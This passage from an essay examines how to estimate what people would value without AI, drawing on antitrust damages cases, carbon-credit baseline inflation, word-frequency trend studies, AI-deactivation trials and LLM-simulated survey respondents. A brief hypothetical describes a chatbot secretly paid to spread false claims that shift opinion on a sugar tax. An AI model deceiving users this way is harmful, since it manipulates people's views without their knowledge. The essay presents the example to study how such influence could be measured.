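These rules don't specify how a court should handle probabilities. Allen and colleagues describe a company that lost the chance to sell a new drug. The drug had a 90 percent chance of being approved and making $2 billion, and a 10 percent chance of being rejected and losing $1 billion. A court may treat approval as certain and award $2 billion, but an economist would weight the outcomes by their probabilities and get 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = $1.7 billion. If the chance of approval were only 40 percent, the court might award nothing, although the lost opportunity would have been worth $200 million. We would make the same kind of error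 if we treated the most likely opinion in a society without AI as certain.

### When nobody can reconstruct the market

In a cartel case, the product usually exists and has a price. *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) concerned products that might have become important if Microsoft had left them alone. Netscape's web browser and Java programming technology could have let people run the same programs on any operating system, which would have made Windows easier to replace. Microsoft used unlawful methods to hold both back. It argued that the government had not shown these products would otherwise have broken its monopoly.

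The appeals court agreed that nobody could confidently reconstruct how these technologies would have developed, but it didn't let Microsoft benefit from that uncertainty. It asked whether the conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly, and whether the two products were real emerging threats at the time. It answered yes to both, so it could infer the causal link. But it required clearer evidence of causation for a drastic remedy, and it set aside an order to split the company in two.

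Judge Amit Mehta followed this approach in the government's case against Google. In 2024, he found that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google argued that rivals would not have done much better without those contracts, but under the *Microsoft* standard the government didn't have to prove how well they would have done.

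Mehta faced that question again in September 2025, when he had to choose a remedy. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. He refused to order the sale, partly because the evidence didn't show that enough of Google's dominance came from the unlawful contracts. He instead banned exclusive contracts, including ones for Google's Gemini chatbot, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google can still pay to be the default search engine. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February.

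Generative AI changed the market between the two decisions. At the first trial, no witness described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing, chatbots were central to the case. Mehta wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades. This made him more cautious about intervening, but more concerned that Google might extend its dominance to chatbots. He was deciding what would help competition from then on, so he didn't need a full account of how search would have developed without the contracts.

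### Removing wrongful influence instead of AI

The rule in *Comcast* suggests a narrower comparison, in which public values are compared with those in a world that still has AI but where particular AI systems don't influence people wrongfully. Suppose a drinks company secretly pays a developer to make its chatbot spread false claims about a sugar tax, and support for the tax falls from 60 to 48 percent. Support would have been 57 percent without the chatbot and 53 percent with an honest version of it.

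| Cause of the fall | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Events unrelated to the chatbot | −3 points |
| What an honest chatbot would have told people | −4 points |
| The false claims | −5 points |

The chatbot's effect is 9 points compared with a world without it, but only 5 of those points come from the deception. A developer who treated 57 percent as the uncorrupted view would also discard the effect of honest conversations. People who changed their minds because of accurate information are like the customers who left for a more efficient competitor, since the change is real but no wrongdoing caused it.

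The narrower world is also much easier to describe and study. Its people know about chatbots, nobody has to explain why AI is absent, and it has the same adults as ours because the two split only recently. Researchers could estimate the 53 percent by giving some users an honest version, as with the two versions of the companion app. They would have to allow for false claims that those users heard from other people.

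However, somebody first has to decide which influence is wrongful. A court does this by applying a law and finding liability before it awards damages. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only where they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Much of the influence that worries people may break no rule. A comparison that removes only deception would leave in place the shift towards self-interest that Rahman and colleagues found, and count it as legitimate.

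Courts also have a simpler quantity to measure, which is money. A bakery that bought flour from a cartel has invoices, and every euro of overcharge is a loss to it. Values have no such unit, and a 5-point fall in support for a sugar tax is a loss to the tax's supporters but a gain to its opponents. Even the many subscribers in *Comcast* shared an interest in lower bills, while the public has no single interest in how values change.

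This also limits how far the rule in *Bigelow* applies. If the false claims could have had an effect of 2 to 8 points, it seems fair to assume 8 when fining the company that spread them, because the company caused the uncertainty and pays for any error. But if a developer assumes 8 when deciding which values the next AI system should follow, some of the harm from any error falls on people who came to oppose the tax for good reasons, because the developer discounts their views.

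## What goes wrong when the party being judged sets the baseline?

When customers sue a company for running a cartel, they propose a but-for price, which is what they would have paid without the cartel. The company can dispute that price, and the judge who decides gains nothing from either figure. Carbon markets often lack this check. The people who sell carbon credits have often also forecast what emissions would have been without their project, and the higher the forecast, the more credits they could sell. An AI developer that estimates what the public would have valued without its products is in a similar position.

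### How a credit works

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. A company can buy credits to offset its emissions. Many credits come from projects that protect tropical forests. A project's developer forecasts how much forest would disappear without the project, measures how much disappears with it, and sells credits for the carbon in the difference.

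Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares without its project. The forest loses 600, so the project earns credits for 400. If losses in similar forests imply that this one would have lost only 640 hectares without the project, the project saved 40 hectares, a tenth of what it claimed. The other 360 hectares lack additionality, meaning that the emissions reductions credited for them would have happened without the payment.

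These empty credits can increase emissions. If each hectare holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer sells 200,000 credits for a real saving of 20,000 tonnes. If a buyer uses them to justify 200,000 tonnes of emissions it would otherwise have cut, the atmosphere ends up with 180,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide than if the credits had not existed.

The forecast of 1,000 hectares was 56 percent too high, but it made the claim ten times too large because a credit is the difference between two larger numbers. Even a forecast 10 percent too high, 704 hectares, would have made the claim 2.6 times too large.

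### What researchers found when they checked

West, Wunder and colleagues studied 26 project sites in six countries in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023). For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of areas outside the project whose past deforestation resembled the site's, and compared deforestation in the two after the project began. Most sites showed no significant reduction. Under the developers' forecasts, 18 of the projects could have generated up to 89 million credits by 2020, but real reductions backed 5.4 million of them, or 6.1 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*.

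Later work evaluates the projects more favourably but still finds that their forecasts were inflated. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects and estimates that 36 of them reduced deforestation, though often by too little to rule out chance. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support. Three, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed too little. Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 52 projects and found evidence for only about 13 percent of tradable credits, according to iDiv, a German research centre that took part.

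Swinfield and colleagues also traced part of the error to the reference areas on which developers based their forecasts. One Peruvian project used adjacent land, but that land took about 14 hours to reach on average, compared with more than 25 for the project, and had less forest left. Across 17 projects, the reference areas were generally easier to reach and less forested than the projects. Past deforestation rates did not differ significantly between the reference areas and the projects, so an auditor who checked only those rates would have missed these differences.

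Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations offset programme, a wind farm qualified if it needed income from credits to be profitable enough to build. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, checked this without a forecast by looking for subsidised Indian wind farms that were larger, windier and closer to the grid than an unsubsidised one built in the same state and year. If the worse site was worth building without credits, the better one almost certainly was too. They found 257 such farms among the 476 in the programme. These farms received 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power, more than they would have received under a lottery.

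*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 studies covering 2,346 projects of several types and estimates that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions.

| Type of project | Credits backed by real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
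| Destroying SF6, another waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% |

The zeros mean the studies found no statistically significant reduction. In the American forests, the baseline was often the average amount of carbon in forests of the same type in the region. Owners who had logged less than average for decades could join and earn credits without changing anything. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme mostly attracts the people it overpays, and it can happen even when nobody has manipulated the baseline.

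HFC-23 has the best score in the table but shows a different danger. It is a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make a refrigerant. They had little reason to destroy it without payment, so the destruction was probably additional. But the credits were worth much more than the refrigerant, which gave factories a perverse incentive to produce more HFC-23 so that they could be paid to destroy it. They could increase their credits this way without changing a forecast. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several plants' refrigerant output each year matched the amount eligible for credits.

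### What the sellers reply

Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, rejected the 2023 findings on forests. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) points out that synthetic controls also rest on assumptions nobody can test, and that researchers could choose whichever settings give the result they want. Some control areas were hundreds of kilometres from the project, and two projects had only one control area each. Verra also argues that developers choose forests under threat, so a control that matches only slope, tree cover and similar features may miss local dangers. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom belonged to a Verra advisory group, allege calculation errors as well.

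Researchers have since tested some of these objections. Critics had suggested that the satellite data used in independent studies detect too little deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues found that one such dataset showed more deforestation inside the projects than the developers' own measurements did. They could not repeat the test in the reference areas because developers had not reported deforestation there. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, examined how much hidden local threats could change the results and concluded that these threats probably can't explain all of the excess credits.

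Verra is right that matched controls are imprecise. For the same 26 projects, one group of researchers estimated that 10.5 percent of the credits were real and another estimated 18.5 percent, and their figures for individual projects agreed only moderately. But both found that developers had claimed several times as many credits as they should have. That finding is robust for the projects as a whole, though the right figure for any one of them remains uncertain.

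### Taking the forecast away from the seller

In November 2023, Verra released new rules, VM0048, that shift much of the forecasting from developers to independent data providers. The providers forecast deforestation for a whole state or country, map where it is most likely, and give each project a share of the total. Because the shares have to fit within that total, developers can no longer all claim that their own forest was in unusual danger. The forecasts last six years instead of ten.

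Early results are encouraging, but they come mostly from recalculating old projects. Calyx Global, which sells ratings of carbon credits, estimates in *VM0048 after two years* (2026) that 15 Brazilian projects would receive about 40 percent fewer credits on average. For a 2025 master's thesis, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, Pankhurst applied the rules to past projects in Colombia. The new baselines were on average 80 percent more conservative, and the resulting forecasts of avoided deforestation were close to independent estimates. Verra had not yet issued any credits under the rules when Calyx Global wrote in April 2026.

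Developers still measure actual deforestation and choose the figure for carbon stored per hectare. Some also requested verification early enough to avoid the new maps. Of five projects in Peru seeking verification, only three were going to use the new maps.

Adverse selection could also persist. Verra argues that excess credits in one area cancel out missing credits elsewhere. But suppose the map predicts a loss of 100 hectares in each of two forests, and their owners know the true figures are 60 and 140. The errors cancel if both owners join. If only the owner of the safer forest joins, that owner earns credits for 40 hectares without preventing any loss.

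Swinfield and colleagues therefore want certifiers to issue credits only after checking what happened in comparable forests. This would also account for changes that no forecaster expected. In Brazil, government action sharply reduced deforestation after 2004, so projects that based their forecasts on earlier years appeared to have achieved part of that reduction. Verra has begun to use continually updated baselines for some managed forests and reports issuing 18,326 credits to a project in the Appalachians under this method (Verra, 2025). West and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately damage the comparison areas, and that suitable areas may not remain available for the whole of a long project.

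Another reform is to discount credits for uncertainty, but this helps little if the forecast is badly biased. Taking 20 percent off the claim of 400 hectares leaves 320, which is still eight times the real gain. Using the lowest plausible baseline would be safer. If independent estimates ran from 620 to 700 hectares, the developer would get credit for 20. That would give too little credit to a project that really saved 40, and some worthwhile projects might never start.

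### Why the errors favour the seller

Developers can overclaim without committing fraud. West and colleagues suggest that developers may have misjudged the future, kept old forecasts after conditions changed, or inflated their baselines to earn more. An outsider who sees only a forecast of 1,000 hectares can't tell which of these happened.

Sellers also know things that the people checking them don't. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025) describes Chinese manufacturers that applied for credits by forecasting a 20 percent fall in their emissions. Their emissions instead rose by 49 percent over four years, mostly because fast-growing companies were more likely to apply and win approval. Those companies presumably knew more about their expansion plans than the officials reviewing their applications did.

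Choosing among methods can produce a large bias even if every method is sound. Suppose five methods each give an unbiased estimate of the 640 hectares, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 hectares. A developer who always uses the highest of the five will forecast about 756 hectares on average and so claim a gain of 156, nearly four times the real gain of 40. Each calculation would pass an audit, because the bias comes from choosing among them.

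In most markets, buyers would eventually notice that they had received less than they paid for. A baker who pays for 400 kilos of flour and receives 40 will complain, but nobody can measure how many trees would have been lost without a forest project. Buyers may even prefer cheap, plentiful credits. REDD-Monitor, in *Caveat emptor*, reports Coglianese and Giles's argument that developers, registries and auditors all benefit from inflated claims, so adding more auditors won't solve the problem.

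### "They would have moved anyway"

An AI developer accused of changing people's values usually gains from a baseline close to what happened, whereas forest developers gain from one far from it.

Suppose the share of people who trust technology companies with their personal data rises from 30 to 40 percent over four years, and would have reached 36 percent without AI. To estimate the share without AI, the developer extends the steepest part of the earlier trend, gets 39 percent, and reports that AI added 1 point. A campaign group that wants chatbots banned uses a slower long-run trend, gets 31 percent, and reports 9 points. Both trends are defensible. But the true effect is 4 points, so the developer understates it by three quarters with a baseline that is only 3 points too high.

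The developer probably also knows more than its critics, because it has users' conversations and the results of tests comparing versions of its product. It could publish only the results that suit it.

The interests of developers and their critics can also reverse when a change is popular. If people become more tolerant of minorities, a developer may want to advertise that its chatbot helped, while critics may prefer to say that the change would have happened anyway. A developer that can choose a new baseline for each question can take credit for the popular changes and deny responsibility for the rest.

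Critics help because they have a reason to find errors that the developer would leave alone. But averaging the two sides' figures doesn't remove the bias, because the side that exaggerates more pulls the average towards its own figure.

### Safeguards for a baseline of values

The simplest safeguard is to file the baseline publicly before the system's release. The filing should specify which AI systems the baseline leaves out and from what date, which survey questions count, how the forecaster will calculate the answers, and how large a gap will count as an effect. If the filed forecast is that 34 to 38 percent will trust technology companies in four years, the developer can't switch to 39 percent after seeing the result.

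A fixed forecast can go out of date, as forecasts did in Brazil. A major data breach might halve trust in technology companies, with or without AI, so the filing should also specify which later data will change the forecast and how. As with the cartel's grain prices, it has to exclude data that AI has influenced.

The developer should not choose or pay the forecaster. A public body could appoint one, fund the work through a levy on all large AI companies, and require those companies to hand over relevant test results. Someone other than the developer should also run the later surveys, because controlling their results would help the developer as much as controlling the forecast. But it's hard to find a forecaster with no stake in public values. Someone who welcomes growing tolerance may want to believe that it would have happened without AI. Using several teams that work separately would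 show where they disagree, but it wouldn't reveal a bias they all share.

As with the forest maps, the forecaster should estimate the combined effect of all AI systems before dividing it among companies. Otherwise two interchangeable chatbots could again each appear harmless. Any division will be partly arbitrary, but the companies' shares will at least add up to the combined effect. Every large developer should also have to take part, and someone else should select the questions, so that companies can't join only where the baseline makes them look good.

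The HFC-23 case is a warning against paying companies to move opinion back towards the baseline. A company could earn more by shifting its users' values and then charging to undo the shift. Even without such payments, a developer judged against a region that lacks its chatbot could hide the chatbot's effect by influencing that region through another product.

These safeguards can stop people from choosing a convenient answer, but they can't supply the missing evidence. Researchers could challenge the forest forecasts because similar forests without projects still existed, but there is no similar society that AI never reached. A baseline filed today branches from a society that already has AI, so it could help judge the next release but could not show what people would value if AI had never existed.

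## What can trends and control groups show over a few years?

Researchers have no society untouched by AI to use as a control, so they have compared the present with the same society's past, with parts of its culture that AI has barely affected, and with people who agree to avoid AI for a while. The most precise work is about words, because archives of text and speech are huge, dated and go back years before ChatGPT. Vocabulary is weak evidence of a person's values, but if it is hard to estimate how often people would have used a word without AI, it will be harder to estimate what opinions they would have held.

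### Extending a line from before ChatGPT

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had suddenly become common (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025). They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. For each word, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, drew a straight line through the two figures and extended it to 2024. They left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it.

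excess = share observed in 2024 − share expected from the line

The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share containing at least one of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", was 13.4 points higher than expected. For a separate set of 291 rarer words, the difference was 13.6 points. Kobak and colleagues conclude that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts.

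The straight line estimates how often each word would have appeared without chatbots. This is a crude assumption, but it can be tested on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than 1 percentage point. Words like "lockdown" broke that pattern during the pandemic. The line can't show what caused a jump, but the kinds of words that jumped can suggest a cause. The pandemic words were nearly all about subject matter, while the 2024 words, such as "delves", were nearly all matters of style. It is hard to think of anything besides chatbots that would have made so many biologists change their style in this way.

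The main rival explanation is that authors picked up these words from AI-written text and then used them unaided. Kobak and colleagues can't separate this from direct chatbot use, though they expect its effect to be smaller and slower. The distinction matters for counting chatbot users, but not for comparing the present with a world without AI, because AI would be the cause either way.

The difference shows up in a follow-up on 1.2 million papers, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained the word "these", and a line fitted to 2018–2022 implied 33 percent. The excess of 17 points undercounts AI-assisted abstracts, because some of them would have contained "these" anyway. If q is the observed share and p the share among unaided authors, the AI-assisted share is at least

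(q − p) / (1 − p) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25 percent

With larger sets of words and full papers, the estimate reaches 89 percent. But if unaided authors have picked up the habit and now use "these" in 42 percent of abstracts, the minimum falls to 0.08/0.58, or about 14 percent, even though AI's effect on the word is still 17 percentage points. Other authors avoid words that sound like a chatbot. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore warn that the trend line becomes less reliable the further it is extended past ChatGPT's release.

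### Words as a control group for other words

People speaking without a script have to choose their own words, whereas an author can paste a chatbot's sentence into a paper. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), later extended to cover podcasts up to April 2026, analysed 824,634 episodes that a classifier had labelled as unscripted conversation. An earlier signal came from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but speakers often read those from notes.

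The researchers built a synthetic control for each word that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", as West and colleagues did for forests. Each control consisted of words whose use had followed a similar path to the overused word's over the six years before ChatGPT. They excluded words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses, and the 20 words closest in meaning to the overused word, which people might use in its place. The method assumes that the word and its control would have kept moving together if ChatGPT had not appeared.

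Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than its control (95 percent interval: 22 to 63). When the researchers repeated the comparison for 100 other words, none departed from its control as sharply. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common.

The researchers found evidence that ChatGPT did more than amplify an existing trend. When they repeated their analysis as if it had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, they found no similar rise. They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When participants described new pictures afterwards, they used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent.

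ChatGPT may also have changed how often people use the control words. If it raised the use of "delve" by 50 percent and of every control word by 10 percent, the comparison would give a rise of only 36 percent (1.5/1.1). Yakura and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they can show that people took up the words ChatGPT uses unusually often more than the control words.

The effect also didn't last. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. The word then became known as a mark of AI writing, and newer models used it less. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15 percent below its control in the same podcasts. Anyone who measured the effect in early 2024 and assumed it would continue would have been wrong about its direction two years later.

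### Changes in slope when a new model arrives

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study something closer to values. They suspect that chatbots learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, which narrows the range of ideas in circulation. They analysed 837,989 conversations, collected over about a year, from a website that gave 167,062 people access to OpenAI's models. They extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from the users' messages and measured how varied these concepts were.

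They then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the days when the site switched from one version of a model to the next. They assumed that other influences on what people write change smoothly, so the old trend would have continued without the switch. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

The other results are mixed. Over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six versions of the test pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The main rival explanation is that people give a new model different work, so what they type changes even if their beliefs don't. Qiu and colleagues controlled for some of this in the test on active users, but say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

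Even if a new version did cause each drop, this test, like the stepwise baseline, compares society only with one where the previous version stayed in place.

### Why a randomised trial does not fill the gap

A randomized trial seems to avoid these difficulties, since chance decides who uses AI and nobody has to extrapolate a trend. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the trial that comes closest to life without AI, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, and blocked more than thirty such products in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, and the fourteen-day group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would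 normally have asked AI.

Those friends and colleagues still had AI and may have passed on what it told them. Employers still expected AI-assisted work, and newspapers still ran articles that journalists had researched with AI. Effects of a treatment on people who did not receive it are called spillovers, and these reach both groups. The trial also can't show what would happen if everyone gave up AI at once and had more reason to ask one another for help. It measured social life and well-being, not values, but a trial of values would have the same limits, and so do the persuasion experiments described at the start.

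Suppose 40 percent of people would put career success above time with friends if AI did not exist. Suppose AI raises that share by 5 percentage points among everyone, through schools, employers and the media, and by another 2 points among people who use it directly.

| Group | Without AI | Effect on everyone | Effect of own use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40% | +5 | +2 | 47% |
| Non-users | 40% | +5 | 0 | 45% |

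The trial compares users at 47 with non-users at 45 and finds an effect of 2 points. AI moved users by 7 points and non-users by 5, but the 5 points they share cancel out in the comparison. Recruiting more people would only make the 2-point estimate more precise.

The effect on everyone could also be negative. If it were −5, the groups would end up at 37 and 35 percent, and the trial would again show +2, although AI had made both groups less career-minded. So, unlike the comparison with a cartel's neighbours, the trial doesn't even give a safe minimum for AI's effect. Researchers could randomise whole towns instead of individuals, which would capture how neighbours influence each other, but the towns would still share national media, laws and large employers.

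### Twitter's control group

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank posts in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of its users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2020 this group still had nearly 2 million accounts active each day. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used the group to measure how much the ranking increased the reach of politicians' posts. In Canada, the ranking raised the reach of the Liberals by 43 percent and of the Conservatives by 167 percent. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one in six of the seven countries studied.

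But users in the control group, who had no ranking, followed people who had it. If the ranking showed someone a post and they shared it, their followers in the control group could see it too. Huszár and colleagues write that such a group "can never be isolated from indirect effects", and expect that their figures understate the true effect. Politicians may also have learned to write posts that the ranking favoured, and both groups would have seen those. Twitter had used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing. The comparison also measures what people saw, which may not match what they came to think.

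The group did have one advantage over people who give up a technology later, because its members had never had ranked timelines. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Among people who already had the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

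One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they stopped using it. People had chosen their original feeds, so the two sets of users may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Still, many of the changes from three years of using ChatGPT may also persist through two weeks without it. An AI company would struggle to maintain a control group like Twitter's, because anyone it turned away could use a competitor's chatbot.

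### How soon forecasts of attitudes fail

The remaining option is to forecast the attitudes themselves from data collected before AI arrived. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which Igor Grossmann and other social scientists tested how well this works. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each party, polarisation and racial bias. They chose which measures to forecast over the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams forecast the following six months.

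The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple rules: take the historical average, let the latest figure drift at random, or extend a straight line. The scientists beat all three rules on only 1 of the 12 measures in the first tournament and 5 in the second. Overall, they were no more accurate in the first tournament than 802 members of the public. In the second, the straight-line rule predicted polarisation with about half the scientists' error.

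In the first tournament, forecast errors were larger in the first six months than in the next six, because the pandemic had pushed many measures away from their usual levels and they then began to return. Measures that had varied more in the past also tended to be harder to predict. A pandemic year is an unusually hard test, but a forecast for a society without AI also has to stay accurate through whatever events occur.

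These errors would be easy to mistake for effects of AI. In the first tournament, the scientists forecast more bias against African Americans than the surveys later showed, perhaps because of the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. If a company had released a popular chatbot in May 2020, someone comparing the forecasts with the results could have credited the chatbot with reducing that bias.

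Newer data helped teams make better forecasts. Teams that took part in both tournaments made errors about a fifth smaller in their autumn forecasts for the winter of 2020–21 than in their spring ones. Someone forecasting life without AI could use newer data only if AI had not influenced it.

### How many years, and which changes

Suppose an attitude drifts at random by about 2 points a year, so that the standard deviation of its drift after t years is 2√t points. To be 95 percent sure that AI raised it, we would need to see it exceed the forecast by more than about 3.3√t points. A sudden 5-point effect passes that test for a little over two years, after which it can't be distinguished from drift. An effect that grows by 1 point a year passes only after about eleven years. By then the forecast is of little use, because a trend estimate that is too low by 1 point a year would produce the same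 gap even if AI had no effect.

These methods suit abrupt changes in things that people record often and that AI affects unevenly, such as word choice. For those, two years seems reasonable and three is possible with caution. For attitudes, the limit is about a year, and only for large shifts on questions whose answers had been stable, in a period without another major shock. Many surveys of values run every two years or less often, which leaves few points from which to estimate a trend. The methods can't detect slow changes in deep values or changes that reach everyone equally. ChatGPT is now four years old, so for a world that branches off at its release, the most useful evidence is what people recorded by about 2024.

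## Can language models simulate opinion in a society without AI?

Trend lines become unreliable within a few years, and they exist only for questions that somebody was already asking. Some researchers get around the lack of past answers by surveying simulated people. A language model can imitate how a retired nurse or a young farmer would answer almost any question, so it might also imitate how they would have answered in a society without AI.

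### How the method works

Each simulated respondent starts as a profile, such as a 58-year-old woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and goes to church. Researchers give the profile to a language model, tell it to answer as that person, and ask the survey questions. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of profiles, then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population:

estimated share = Σ_i w_i · y_i / Σ_i w_i

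y_i is 1 if respondent i agrees and 0 if not, and w_i is the number of real people that respondent represents. Suppose half the simulated respondents have degrees, compared with 35 percent of the population. If 60 percent of the graduates and 40 percent of the others agree, the unweighted share who agree is 50 percent and the weighted share is 47 percent.

The wording of the instructions can affect the simulated opinions. A template in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tells the model to give exactly one answer and, if unsure, to choose the one that best fits the evidence. If 60 percent of women like the one in Ohio oppose assisted dying, a model following this instruction may answer that way for all of them. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) instead asks each persona for a distribution over the answers, which should preserve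 more of the disagreement.

Interest in the method grew after *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns of attitudes in many American subgroups. But Shibani Santurkar and colleagues soon showed that models' opinions reflected only a narrow part of the public. James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated samples could match people's average answers, but that the simulated answers varied too little and related to one another differently than people's do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) lists these among the early findings. The models in these studies are now several generations old, but newer ones still have some of the same faults.

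### Accuracy compared with people's own consistency

The most thorough test comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since updated with a newer model. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 predict, for each person, answers it had not been shown. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again and matched their earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

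| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The last column can make a method look better than it is, since a method that uses no information about the individual still scores 75 percent. The 85 percent in the study's first version, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) discusses, was also a relative figure. In absolute terms, using someone's demographics was only about 1 point more accurate than guessing the most common answer.

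Survey answers alone did about as well as the interview, at 69.3 percent. This is useful because researchers can't go back and interview people before ChatGPT, but they still have survey answers from that time. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) builds each simulated person from about 175 survey answers.

Simulations that predict individuals accurately can still produce an unrealistic public. The answers of Park and colleagues' simulated people varied 70 percent as much as real people's when the simulations used only demographics, and 87 percent as much when they used interviews and surveys. The simulated people also overreacted in five psychology experiments. The typical effect was 8.2 times too large with demographics and 4.9 times too large with interviews and surveys, although the simulations were good at predicting which experiments had larger effects. This overreaction is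 a serious problem for a baseline, which depends on how people would respond to different circumstances.

Simulated opinions are also unstable. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, simulations of them showed about twice as much change as the people did, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). Someone who simulated a public at two dates could therefore mistake the model's inconsistency for a change in values.

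*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared language models' predictions with a later survey of real people. On most questions, the simulated answers clustered on one or two options, while the real answers spread across the scale. One model predicted that 4 percent of residents would know nothing about one subject, but the actual figure was 56 percent. People's answers to repeated questions had hardly changed since the previous year, so changing opinion can't explain the errors.

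### Models with a cutoff date

To simulate the past, a model has to leave out what happened later. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably do this. In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed using models trained only on historical text. They hoped that answers from such "faux individuals" could reflect the psychology of past societies, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*.

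Several groups have built these models since late 2025. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest, Talkie, which they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly 98 percent of them from books in Harvard's libraries. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for Classical Chinese.

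Later text can easily leak in. A catalogue may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, which is how text about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM's training data. Luo and colleagues test for leakage by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from each decade:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

P is the probability the model gives to the description. Surprise rises around the cutoff for historical models but stays flat for a modern one.

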